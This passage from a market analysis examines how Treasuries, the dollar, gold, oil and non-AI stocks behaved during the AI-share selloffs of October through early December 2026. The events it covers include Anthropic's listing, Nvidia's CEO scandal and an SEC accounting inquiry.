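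Investors sold other chipmakers anyway. The chip index fell more than 7% on Friday, and technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.2%. Michael James, an equity trader at Rosenblatt Securities, had blamed Intel's forecast and the gloom it caused for the first losses on Thursday evening. Sahak Manuelian of Wedbush Securities thought that after such a steep rise, AI shares were bound to fall hard once people began taking money out.

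Lang and Uberti (2026) write in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that earlier scares had usually started with small companies deep in debt, and that the largest technology companies had then calmed investors by reporting large profits. This time the worry came from the largest companies themselves, not from the AI laboratories. Earlier in the week, a filing by Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, had shown soaring revenue, although reports in mid-October had suggested its growth was stalling.

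### Treasuries, the dollar and other shares on 29 and 30 October

| | 14–16 October | Thu 29 October | Fri 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | −3.9% | −1.4% | −2.9% |
| 10-year yield | −13.8 basis points | −7 basis points | −5.8 basis points |
| Dollar index | −0.3% | — | +0.04% |
| Shares outside AI | Health care and staples rose | Four in five S&P 500 stocks rose | Staples, utilities and energy rose |
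| Gold | — | −0.5% (futures) | −3.6% (spot) |
| Brent crude | Higher over the week | −0.4% | +2.4% |

The 10-year yield ended the week at 4.931%, according to *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The yield fell 11 or 12 basis points over Thursday and Friday, but sources differ on how much of that fall came on Thursday. *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an AP report published by Fortune, gives a Thursday drop of 11 basis points to 4.94%, while the government's series shows a drop of 7.

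That raised the price of a 10-year Treasury by about 0.9%. The S&P 500 lost 2.1% over the same two days, so a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds lost about 0.9%, compared with nearly 1.3% if bond prices had not changed. Treasuries protected investors better than they had in mid-October, when yields rose slightly on the Nasdaq's worst day.

But shorter maturities led the rally this time. On Friday the 2-year yield fell 6.6 basis points and the 30-year only 2.0. The duration formula from section 4 implies that rates for years 10 to 30 rose by about 2 basis points that day. They were almost unchanged over Thursday and Friday together, whereas in mid-October they had fallen by about 14. Investors were lowering their expectations for interest rates within the next decade, which fits weaker growth or fewer Fed rate rises. The late-October rally gives little support to the idea that less borrowing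 by AI companies was pulling down long-term yields, especially as Microsoft was selling $25 billion of new bonds at the time.

The economic data gave bond investors little reason to buy. Dow Jones (2026) reported on Thursday that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter and that the Fed's preferred measure of inflation had accelerated to 3.6% in September. But household incomes rose less than expected, and consumer spending barely grew after inflation. For the second time in a month, yields fell despite strong growth and high inflation.

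This time the dollar did not fall. The dollar index edged up 0.04% on Friday to 101.92, within a tenth of a point of where it had ended the week of 16 October, despite two weeks of falling AI shares. Lower American yields should have weakened the dollar slightly on Friday, but *The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026) reports that yields in Japan, Australia and New Zealand also dropped, so the dollar lost less of its yield advantage than the American figures alone suggest. The euro slipped 0.13%, which accounts for the small rise in the index.

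Reuters reported that the selling of AI shares had created demand for safe havens other than the dollar, meaning mainly the yen. The yen rose 0.1% on Friday, but the Bank of Japan had just raised its inflation forecast, which would have supported the currency even without the selloff. Followers of the "AI dollar" argument could point out that the dollar did not attract safe-haven buying, but they had no evidence that foreigners were leaving it.

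Shares outside AI did well on Thursday. AP calculated that the S&P 500 would have risen without Alphabet, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reported gains in eight of the index's eleven sectors. Eli Lilly rose 6.6%, but its sales had grown 39% and it had raised its forecast for the year, so its shares would probably have jumped whatever Alphabet did. Norwegian Cruise Line, which is not a defensive stock, gained 13.4% on its own results. With so many companies reporting results at once, Thursday's gains are weak evidence that money moved out of AI.

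Friday was a better test, and the result was less encouraging. If AI-linked shares made up 45% of the S&P 500 and fell as much as the technology sector, they took 1.9% off the index. The index lost 1.8%, so everything else gained about 0.1% on average. The same calculation gave the same answer for 14 October. Energy was the strongest sector, helped by high oil prices and large refining profits at Exxon and Chevron.

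trend.at's *US-Börsen schwach* (2026) put the Nasdaq-100's loss for the month at almost 6% early on Friday. That index covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance. From their records on 6 October to the end of the month, the Nasdaq Composite lost 7.8% and the S&P 500 lost 3.1%. If AI-linked shares fell in line with the Nasdaq, the rest of the S&P 500 gained about 0.9%. If they fell 10%, which is possible given how badly chipmakers did, the rest gained about 2.6%. Either gain would be respectable over three and a half weeks of falling indexes, but much of it came from oil and good company results.

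### Oil rose and gold fell

Cheaper oil can also push bond yields down by lowering expected inflation, and AP gave it as one reason for Thursday's fall. Brent lost 0.4% that day by one measure and 0.8% by AP's, which probably follows a later delivery month. On 28 July, the 10-year yield fell 5 basis points as oil dropped 4.4%. Even if oil caused all of that fall in the yield, at the same ratio it would account for less than one basis point on Thursday.

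The explanation fails completely on Friday. Traders feared that the war with Iran would escalate after the following Tuesday's midterm elections, and a tanker came under attack in the Strait of Hormuz. Brent settled at $117.63, a six-month high. It rose 2% over the two days, yet yields fell. Higher oil prices had usually pushed yields up in 2026, so this fall is better evidence for a growth shock than anything in the behavior of AI shares. But oil may have become expensive enough to damage growth by itself, which would lower yields independently of Alphabet and Intel.

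Gold lost 3.6% on Friday and reached a one-year low of about $3,875 an ounce. Waters, using a slightly different price, has it down 3.3%. Reuters attributed the fall to costly energy and stubborn inflation, which had led investors to expect high interest rates for longer. Gold pays no interest, so high rates make it less attractive. But the 2-year yield, which follows expectations for the Fed, fell that day, so Reuters' explanation holds only if the people selling gold and the people buying Treasuries disagreed about rates. Some investors may have sold gold to cover losses elsewhere, which would fit with silver losing 6.4% and bitcoin 2.5%.

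Waters argues that investors put their money into Treasuries by default because nearly every other refuge had failed. Gold and bitcoin fit that argument, but staples, utilities and the yen all rose a little on Friday. Fund flows also fit it poorly. According to *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆* (卜, 2026), Bank of America strategist Michael Hartnett reported on 29 October that technology funds had taken in $5.3 billion in the latest week, their fifth weekly inflow in a row. Bond funds took in $15.4 billion and share funds $56.6 billion, while gold funds had their first outflow since July. These figures predate Friday's selloff and cover only part of the market, but they don't show investors abandoning AI shares for government bonds.

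Unlike his own bank's analysts, who favored a growth-shock reading, Hartnett thought high bond yields were holding AI shares back. The largest cloud companies had sold $182 billion of bonds in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2024, and Bank of America expected their combined free cash flow to fall from $240 billion in 2024 to −$180 billion in 2027. Companies in that position need cheap credit, so he expected AI shares to recover properly only when yields came down, most likely in the first half of 2027.

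AI shares and yields both fell on 29 and 30 October. If yields were driving the shares from day to day, the shares should have risen, so doubts about AI were probably moving the bond market on those days. Hartnett's theory could still be right over several months. High yields make borrowing expensive, the strain shows up in company results, investors sell the shares, and yields fall only after that.

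### How much do two episodes prove?

The 10-year yield fell on five of six October days when the Nasdaq lost more than 1% (the 8th, 14th, 16th, 22nd, 29th and 30th). If yields had been equally likely to rise or fall each day, they would have fallen on at least five of the six about 11% of the time (7 ÷ 64). The pattern is suggestive, but a statistician would not normally treat it as proof. The days were also not independent, because the same worries about borrowing and the same crowded bets against Treasuries were present on all of them.

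The size of the protection is even less certain. Over the six days, the Nasdaq lost about 12 percentage points and the 10-year yield fell by about 38 basis points, so 10-year Treasuries gained roughly 0.25% for each 1% the Nasdaq lost. Half of that gain came on 22 October, and excluding that day, the figure is about 0.16%.

The late-October test settles a question that the mid-October selloff left open. Treasuries could rally in an AI selloff even with inflation near 4% and oil well above $100. The Fed had just met, so the rally didn't depend on a sudden change in the odds for that meeting. After July, pessimists about the 60/40 portfolio had reason to doubt that Treasuries could do this. But a second rally two weeks after the first can't show whether the protection would last for months or survive another Fed rate increase.

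Both episodes also began with investors expecting more rate rises, which favored Treasuries because yields could fall without a rate cut. The 10-year yield fell 38 basis points from its highest close on 5 October to the end of the month, leaving less room for this kind of decline. Further falls would need either weaker economic data or a Fed ready to ease. They might also need an actual reduction in AI capex, and at the end of October the companies doing most of the spending still planned to increase it.

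## November and early December: a deeper fall with less shelter in bonds

By the close on Friday 20 November, the S&P 500 had lost 11.6% since its record of 6 October and the Nasdaq had lost 18.1%. The S&P 500 was down only 3.1% at the end of October, so November was a much harder test of what protects investors when AI shares fall. Treasuries still gained on the worst days, but over the first three weeks of November they gained almost nothing, while the dollar rose.

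| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | 10-year yield | Dollar index | Shares outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 5 Nov | −4.4% | Worst day since April 2025 | 4.84% the next morning in Asia | 101.55 the next morning | Dow −3.4% |
| Thu 12 Nov | 7,592.40 (−0.35%) | 25,366.09 (−0.39%) | 5.105% (+11.6 basis points) | 103.18 (+0.3%) | Dow −0.36% |
| Tue 17 Nov | 7,340.53 (−1.03%) | 24,328.38 (−0.74%) | 5.10% (−2 basis points) | — | All 11 sectors fell |
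| Thu 19 Nov | 7,175.83 (−2.02%) | 23,879.20 (−2.25%) | 5.05% | — | Over nine in ten S&P 500 stocks fell |
| Fri 20 Nov | 6,910.39 (−3.70%) | 22,617.73 (−5.28%) | As low as 4.91% (−14 basis points) | Near a 19-month high | Staples +0.68% |
| Mon 23 Nov | 7,237.17 (+4.73%) | 24,089.56 (+6.51%) | — | — | — |
| Thu 3 Dec | Lower during trading | — | — | 105.03 (+0.26%) | — |

### Elections, a resignation and an accounting inquiry

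The first large fall followed the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates who wanted to slow the construction of data centers had won federal and state races, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026), an AP report. On 5 November investors also worried about high borrowing costs. By late that morning AMD was down 15.9%, CoreWeave 14.9% and Nvidia 8.3% (The Korea Times' *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026)). Investors now doubted that governments would let AI companies build more data centers, in addition to their main doubt in October, which was whether the companies could pay for them.

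Shares recovered within a week. Strong results from CoreWeave lifted AI stocks on 11 November (CNA, *Tech bounce lifts global stocks as dollar gains*, 2026), and on 12 November the S&P 500 closed slightly above its end-October level.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 11 November after news of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for Beijing. Nvidia's shares fell 4.3% the next day, but AMD's rose 5.9% and Broadcom's 5.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (2026), a Reuters report. Investors treated the scandal as Nvidia's problem alone, and some moved their money to its competitors.

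That changed the following week. The S&P 500 lost 1.9% on Monday 16 November and another 1% on Tuesday. After Tuesday's close, Nvidia reported better results than analysts expected, with record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion (Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.3% and Nvidia plunges 14% after news about SEC* (2026)), but this brought only brief relief.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November. The company had sold them at $83 each, above its initial range, and they rose as high as $115.10 before closing at $97.17. The S&P 500 was up 1.3% in the morning but finished down 2%. Matt Maley of Miller Tabak suggested in 财联社 that investors had bought AI shares in anticipation of the listing and sold them afterwards.

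On Friday, reports emerged that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia fell 14%, leaving it more than 40% below its October peak, and AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Waters's *$6 Trillion Gone in Five Days* (2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly asked whether Nvidia had raised its revenue through illicit sales to China through Southeast Asia. Investors had long used Nvidia's revenue to judge demand for all AI chips. If some of that revenue came from sales that could not continue, they had a reason to sell other chipmakers' shares too.

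On Monday 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang. Its shares rose 31.5%, their largest daily gain since May 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). That put them about 13% above Thursday's close, and the S&P 500 recovered all of Friday's loss. Huang's return did not make borrowing cheaper or data centers easier to build, so much of Friday's fall must have reflected alarm about Nvidia itself.

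AI shares fell again on Tuesday while much of the rest of the market rose (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*). By Friday 27 November, AI shares had recovered and the S&P 500 had finished its best week since April 2025.

Early December was calmer, but Nvidia still held the Nasdaq back on 2 December. The portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek said in CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq* (2026) that investors had forgiven Huang but lawmakers and regulators had not. Senators questioned Huang the next day. On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell again over concerns about OpenAI's growth prospects. By then Nvidia had confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late.

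### Was there a flight to safety?

Over the weekend of 21–22 November, Bruce K. Lee, founder of Keebeck Wealth Management, concluded from a 10-year yield still near 5% that Treasuries were failing as a refuge. "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it," he told Brady (2026), in *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*. Other accounts of the same days suggest the opposite. Xinhua described investors fleeing to government bonds on Friday, and Waters wrote that by the afternoon Treasuries were the only thing anyone wanted to own.

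Much of the disagreement comes from where the measurement starts:

| Period | S&P 500 | 10-year yield | Price of a 10-year Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October to 30 October | −3.1% | 5.31% to 4.93% | +2.9% |
| 30 October to 12 November | +0.2% | 4.93% to 5.105% | −1.3% |
| 12 November to 20 November | −9.0% | 5.105% to between 4.91% and 5% | +0.8% to +1.5% |
| Whole period | −11.6% | 5.31% to between 4.91% and 5% | +2.4% to +3.1% |

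The prices are estimates based on a duration of 7.7 and exclude interest. The yield is measured from its highest close, on 5 October, and the S&P 500 from its record on 6 October. The range for 20 November runs from the day's lowest yield to Brady's figure of about 5%.

Treasuries reduced losses slightly over the whole period, so "no flight to safety" is too strong. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% Treasuries lost about 6%, compared with 7% if bond prices had stayed flat. But all of that benefit came by the end of October. Between 30 October and 20 November, the S&P 500 lost 8.8% while a 10-year Treasury returned somewhere between −0.5% and 0.2%, so investors who bought Treasuries after the late-October rally got almost no protection.

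Bonds still tended to gain on days when AI shares fell, but a rise in yields between the selloffs wiped out their earlier gains. After the rout of 5 November, the 10-year yield was near its lowest level since 10 September (Dunya News' *Dollar holds, yen gains as equity rout saps risk appetite* (2026), a Reuters report). From 6 to 12 November it rose by more than a quarter of a percentage point. On 17 November it climbed toward 5.15% in the morning, then fell back to 5.10% as AI shares dropped and investors looked for safer assets (Newsday's *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026), an AP report).

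Treasuries also gained less relative to the Nasdaq's losses in November's big fall. From 12 to 20 November they returned between 0.07% and 0.14% for each 1% that the Nasdaq lost, compared with 0.25% on the six bad days of October, or 0.16% excluding the exceptional rally of 22 October.

Lee's complaint is more valid for borrowers than for bondholders. Bondholders gain whenever yields fall, even from 5.3% to 5%, but homebuyers and data-center companies pay rates that depend on the level of yields. US mortgage rates were still above 7.3%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reported that homebuilders' confidence fell to 25 in November from 29 in October. By late November, housing had not seen the relief that lower interest rates might bring in an AI bust (section 6).

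### Why yields stayed near 5%

The most direct explanation is that investors expected the Fed to raise its rate. On 6 November, the morning after the post-election rout, futures prices implied a roughly 70% chance of a quarter-point rise in December, down from more than 80% two days earlier. Then consumer prices came in higher than expected again, and on 12 November President Trump said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran. That day futures implied a rise of 0.29 percentage points, equivalent to a 100% chance of at least a quarter-point rise and a 16% chance of a half-point one.

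The minutes of the Fed's October meeting later showed that almost all officials thought another rate rise would probably be appropriate in December. On 20 November, with the Nasdaq down 5%, investors still considered a December rise nearly certain. Treasuries had gained in mid-October partly because investors stopped expecting a rate rise that had briefly looked likely. In November a collapse in AI shares could make investors doubt the rises planned for 2027, but it hardly changed their expectations for December.

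The larger rise in short-term yields supports this account. Between 6 and 12 November, the 2-year yield rose by about 40 basis points, from 4.47% to 4.867%, while the 10-year yield rose by about 26. This is what we would expect if investors foresaw a higher policy rate. If they had mainly been worried about lending to the government for decades, long-term yields should have risen more than short-term ones.

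Federal debt, which had reached a record $40 trillion, may still have been an underlying concern, since hopes of growing out of it depended largely on AI (section 7). Bond yields support this only weakly. On 16 October the 30-year yield was 35 basis points above the 10-year. On 20 November, with the 30-year yield at about 5.36%, the gap was between 36 and 45 basis points, depending on the quote used for the 10-year. The extra yield investors required to hold the longest bonds had therefore risen slightly, at most.

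Brady adds that America's trading partners bought 60% fewer Treasuries in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Japan, the largest foreign holder, had cut its buying by 99%, and South Korea and Taiwan had sold more than they bought. Lee blames the trade war, since the countries facing American tariffs also buy American debt.

Those percentages may be less alarming than they sound. Brady gives no dollar amounts, but her mention of net sellers suggests that she is comparing net purchases (purchases minus sales), which swing widely. If foreigners buy $500 billion of Treasuries and sell $400 billion, they add $100 billion to their holdings. If they then buy 12% less and sell the same amount, they add only $40 billion. Their net purchases have fallen 60%, but they still own more Treasuries than before. Likewise, a 99% fall means that Japan had almost stopped adding to its holdings,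 not that it was selling them off.

US Treasury data also show large net foreign purchases of American shares and corporate bonds in the twelve months to August (section 5). More of the money foreigners were sending to the United States was going to companies. Some of that money was financing the AI build-out, so the boom may have been drawing foreign buyers away from Treasuries.

Japan had another reason to buy fewer Treasuries. It had intervened several times during the year, with American help, to support the yen, which reached a 40-year low in July, according to the Reuters report *Dollar climbs on Fed rate hike expectations, safe-haven boost* (AsiaOne, 2026). To lift its currency, a government sells dollars, which it often raises by selling Treasuries or not replacing those that mature. Defending the yen could therefore explain some of the missing Japanese demand, whatever Japanese officials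 thought of American tariffs.

Whatever their cause, weak foreign purchases can't explain why Treasuries protected investors less in November than in October. Brady's figures, which end in August, show that foreign demand was already weak before Treasuries rallied in October. That weakness may have kept yields higher throughout the autumn, but the inflation report and the Fed are a much better fit for the change between the two months.

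### The dollar reverses its October fall

The dollar index slipped from 101.92 at the end of October to 101.55 by the morning of 6 November. Analysts at the Singapore bank OCBC said that lower American yields were weakening the dollar's appeal as a haven. They preferred the yen as protection against trouble centered on the United States, which would have been a reasonable lesson to draw from October.

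The dollar then climbed to 103.18 on 12 November and 105.03 on 3 December, when it touched its highest level since March 2025 during the day. It had gained in 15 of the previous 18 sessions. The yen fell from 157.40 per dollar on 6 November to 161.47 on 2 December, so investors who had followed OCBC's advice were about 2.5% worse off than if they had kept dollars.

Higher American interest rates explain the first part of this rise. The rule of thumb from section 5 implies that, given the yield changes of 6–12 November, the dollar should have risen 0.8% using the 2-year yield or 2.6% using the 10-year, if foreign yields stayed the same. The dollar index rose 1.6%.

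Interest rates explain less of the dollar's strength after 12 November, because the dollar kept its gains on 20 November even though Treasury yields fell. Reuters attributed the dollar's rise on 3 December to the coming Fed decision and to demand for safety after bitcoin lost 12.4% in a day. New claims for unemployment benefits had also dropped to 181,000, the fewest in more than 57 years, and a survey of service companies showed faster growth. Strong American growth and fear, the two ends of the dollar smile, were probably both lifting the dollar a little in early December.

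The dollar rose in November even though technology shares fell much further than in October, which counts against the "AI dollar" argument. By George Saravelos's test (section 5), investors were more likely to be cutting positions that had grown too large than lowering their expectations for AI investment. His argument could still prove right if the Fed stopped raising rates, because the rate rises would no longer hide the effect of foreigners selling or hedging their shares. But an investor who had treated mid-October as a preview and bet against the dollar would have lost about 3% by 3 December.

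The dollar's strength also counts against the idea that foreigners were abandoning American assets. In April 2025, when many investors seemed to be doing so, the dollar fell while Treasury yields rose. From 6 to 12 November 2026, the dollar and yields both rose, as they had in the inflation shock of May.

### Staples, utilities and Caterpillar

Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 7.11% on 20 November. Consumer staples gained 0.68% and health care fell 0.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower; Technology leads the decline* (2026). Walmart rose 1.52%, but it was another defensive stock with good news of its own, having raised its forecast for the year the day before.

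Shares outside those two sectors offered little shelter. If AI-linked shares made up 45% of the S&P 500 and fell in line with the technology sector, they accounted for 3.2 percentage points of the index's 3.7% loss that Friday, and all the other shares fell by about 0.9% on average. The same calculation gives a small gain for the other shares on both 14 and 30 October.

Thursday had been worse in one respect, because technology did not lead the decline. Among the Dow's 30 companies, only Chevron rose, by 0.3%, and the insurer UnitedHealth lost more than 5%. The VIX closed at 28.44, implying a typical daily move of 1.8%, compared with 1.1% in mid-October. Nine in ten stocks fell together, so rotation between stocks no longer held the VIX down.

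Utilities lost 1.6% on Tuesday 17 November, more than technology-heavy indexes did. Investors had come to value some power companies as suppliers to data centers, and the election had put future data centers in doubt. That is a likelier cause than higher Treasury yields, which often hurt utilities, because the 10-year yield eased slightly that day. Banks fell even more, which AP attributed to concern about what a pullback in AI spending would do to the wider economy.

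The AI trade had spread as far as Caterpillar, which is best known for construction and mining machines. So much of its growth now came from data centers that, as Brady puts it, its shares traded like those of an AI infrastructure company. They fell 5% on Friday 20 November, when the industrial sector lost 3.1%, and about 28% over a month. Makers of cooling and power equipment face the same risk, because their orders depend on projects that still need financing and permits.

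Nvidia's troubles could spread to such companies. Brady notes that Nvidia's deals with neoclouds depend on those customers finding financing, and that Nvidia backs some of them. When Nvidia's shares lose 40%, its backing may be worth less to a lender. The neocloud then pays more to borrow or builds less, and suppliers such as Caterpillar lose orders. Brady says this risk is hard to measure because the details of the deals are often unclear.

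The Dow lost 8% in the week of 16–20 November and the S&P 500 lost 8.6%, so owning large companies outside the AI trade was almost no help in the worst week. In the week of the mid-October selloff, the Dow had gained 0.7%.

Over a longer period it did help. By 7 December the technology sector had lost about 9% in a month, while staples, utilities, industrials and communication services had kept their gains, according to 财联社. Industrials held up despite Caterpillar because the sector also includes airlines, railways and defense companies. Investors sold nearly everything for a few days in mid-November, then bought back the non-AI shares. This suggests that many sold because they needed cash or wanted less risk, not because they thought Walmart or a railway was worth less.

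### Had the bubble burst?

Waters thought the AI bubble "died somewhere between Thursday's open and Friday's close". He cited widespread losses, which he put at more than $6 trillion for American shares in a single week, and noted that most of Anthropic's new shareholders had paid over $90 on Thursday for shares worth $88.91 a day later. Taiwan's market had its worst week since 1991. Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, was less categorical but told Xinhua that no market could withstand a full unwinding of the technology trade.

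Waters' verdict came at an unlucky time, as the S&P 500 regained all of Friday's loss on the next trading day. But a sharp rebound doesn't refute him. The Nasdaq rose 14% on 3 January 2001, its largest daily gain ever, then lost more than half its value before bottoming out. The listing is weaker evidence for his case. First-day buyers lost money, but the sale raised $81.3 billion. To the extent that the money went to Anthropic rather than earlier shareholders, it made one of the largest users of computing power better able to pay for its computing.

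Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, said in 财联社 that the bubble was fading rather than bursting. He said investors pulled out and held cash in 2008, but would now move their money to other parts of the economy and the market. Sector returns fit this description over the month to 7 December, but not over 17–20 November.

Brusuelas also argued that OpenAI is not very important in a $33 trillion economy. The $50 billion of financing that Broadcom was arranging for OpenAI in October is only about 0.15% of that. But OpenAI is important because of the spending by others that depends on it. Lenders and suppliers had made plans assuming that OpenAI and a few similar companies would keep paying for data centers.

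Luke Tilley, chief economist at Wilmington Trust, blamed part of the weakness on Nvidia, which he said had acted for years as the central bank of the AI business. The rebound on 23 November supports his point about Nvidia. Tilley saw many warning signs but did not think it was time to invest defensively. Michael Antonelli of the investment firm Baird took a position between Tilley's and Waters'. He thought markets were pricing in the end of unlimited spending on AI, but did not think the bull market in shares, which began in October 2022, was over.

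Profits were the optimists' best argument. Nvidia had beaten analysts' forecasts again, and on 12 November its shares cost only 12 times expected annual earnings, the lowest multiple since 2012. The share price had fallen much faster than analysts' forecasts, so Nvidia was cheap if those forecasts were right. But analysts tend to be too optimistic, as Owen Lamont's figures in section 2 show, and the questions about Nvidia's accounts made even its past revenue less certain. In the dot-com bust, too, share prices fell before most forecasts did.

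The losses had become large enough to affect the economy. If American shares were worth about $70 trillion before the worst week, as Waters estimates, they had lost roughly $8 trillion between the October record and 20 November. That is nearly a quarter of the $35 trillion loss in Gita Gopinath's scenario. If prices stayed down, Americans bore the whole loss and they cut spending by 3.5 cents for each dollar lost, consumer spending would fall by up to $290 billion a year, or about 1.3%. The true effect was probably much smaller, because foreigners own a sizable share of the market and the S&P 500 recovered nearly 5% on the first trading day after 20 November.

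November's bad news was an election, a scandal, a disappointing listing and an accounting inquiry. Each gave investors a reason to expect less AI capex later, but none was a report that companies had already cut it. In mid-November AP still counted AI investment among the things keeping the American economy growing. The weak jobs report of 4 December ended talk of a half-point rate rise that month, although investors still thought a smaller one was possible.
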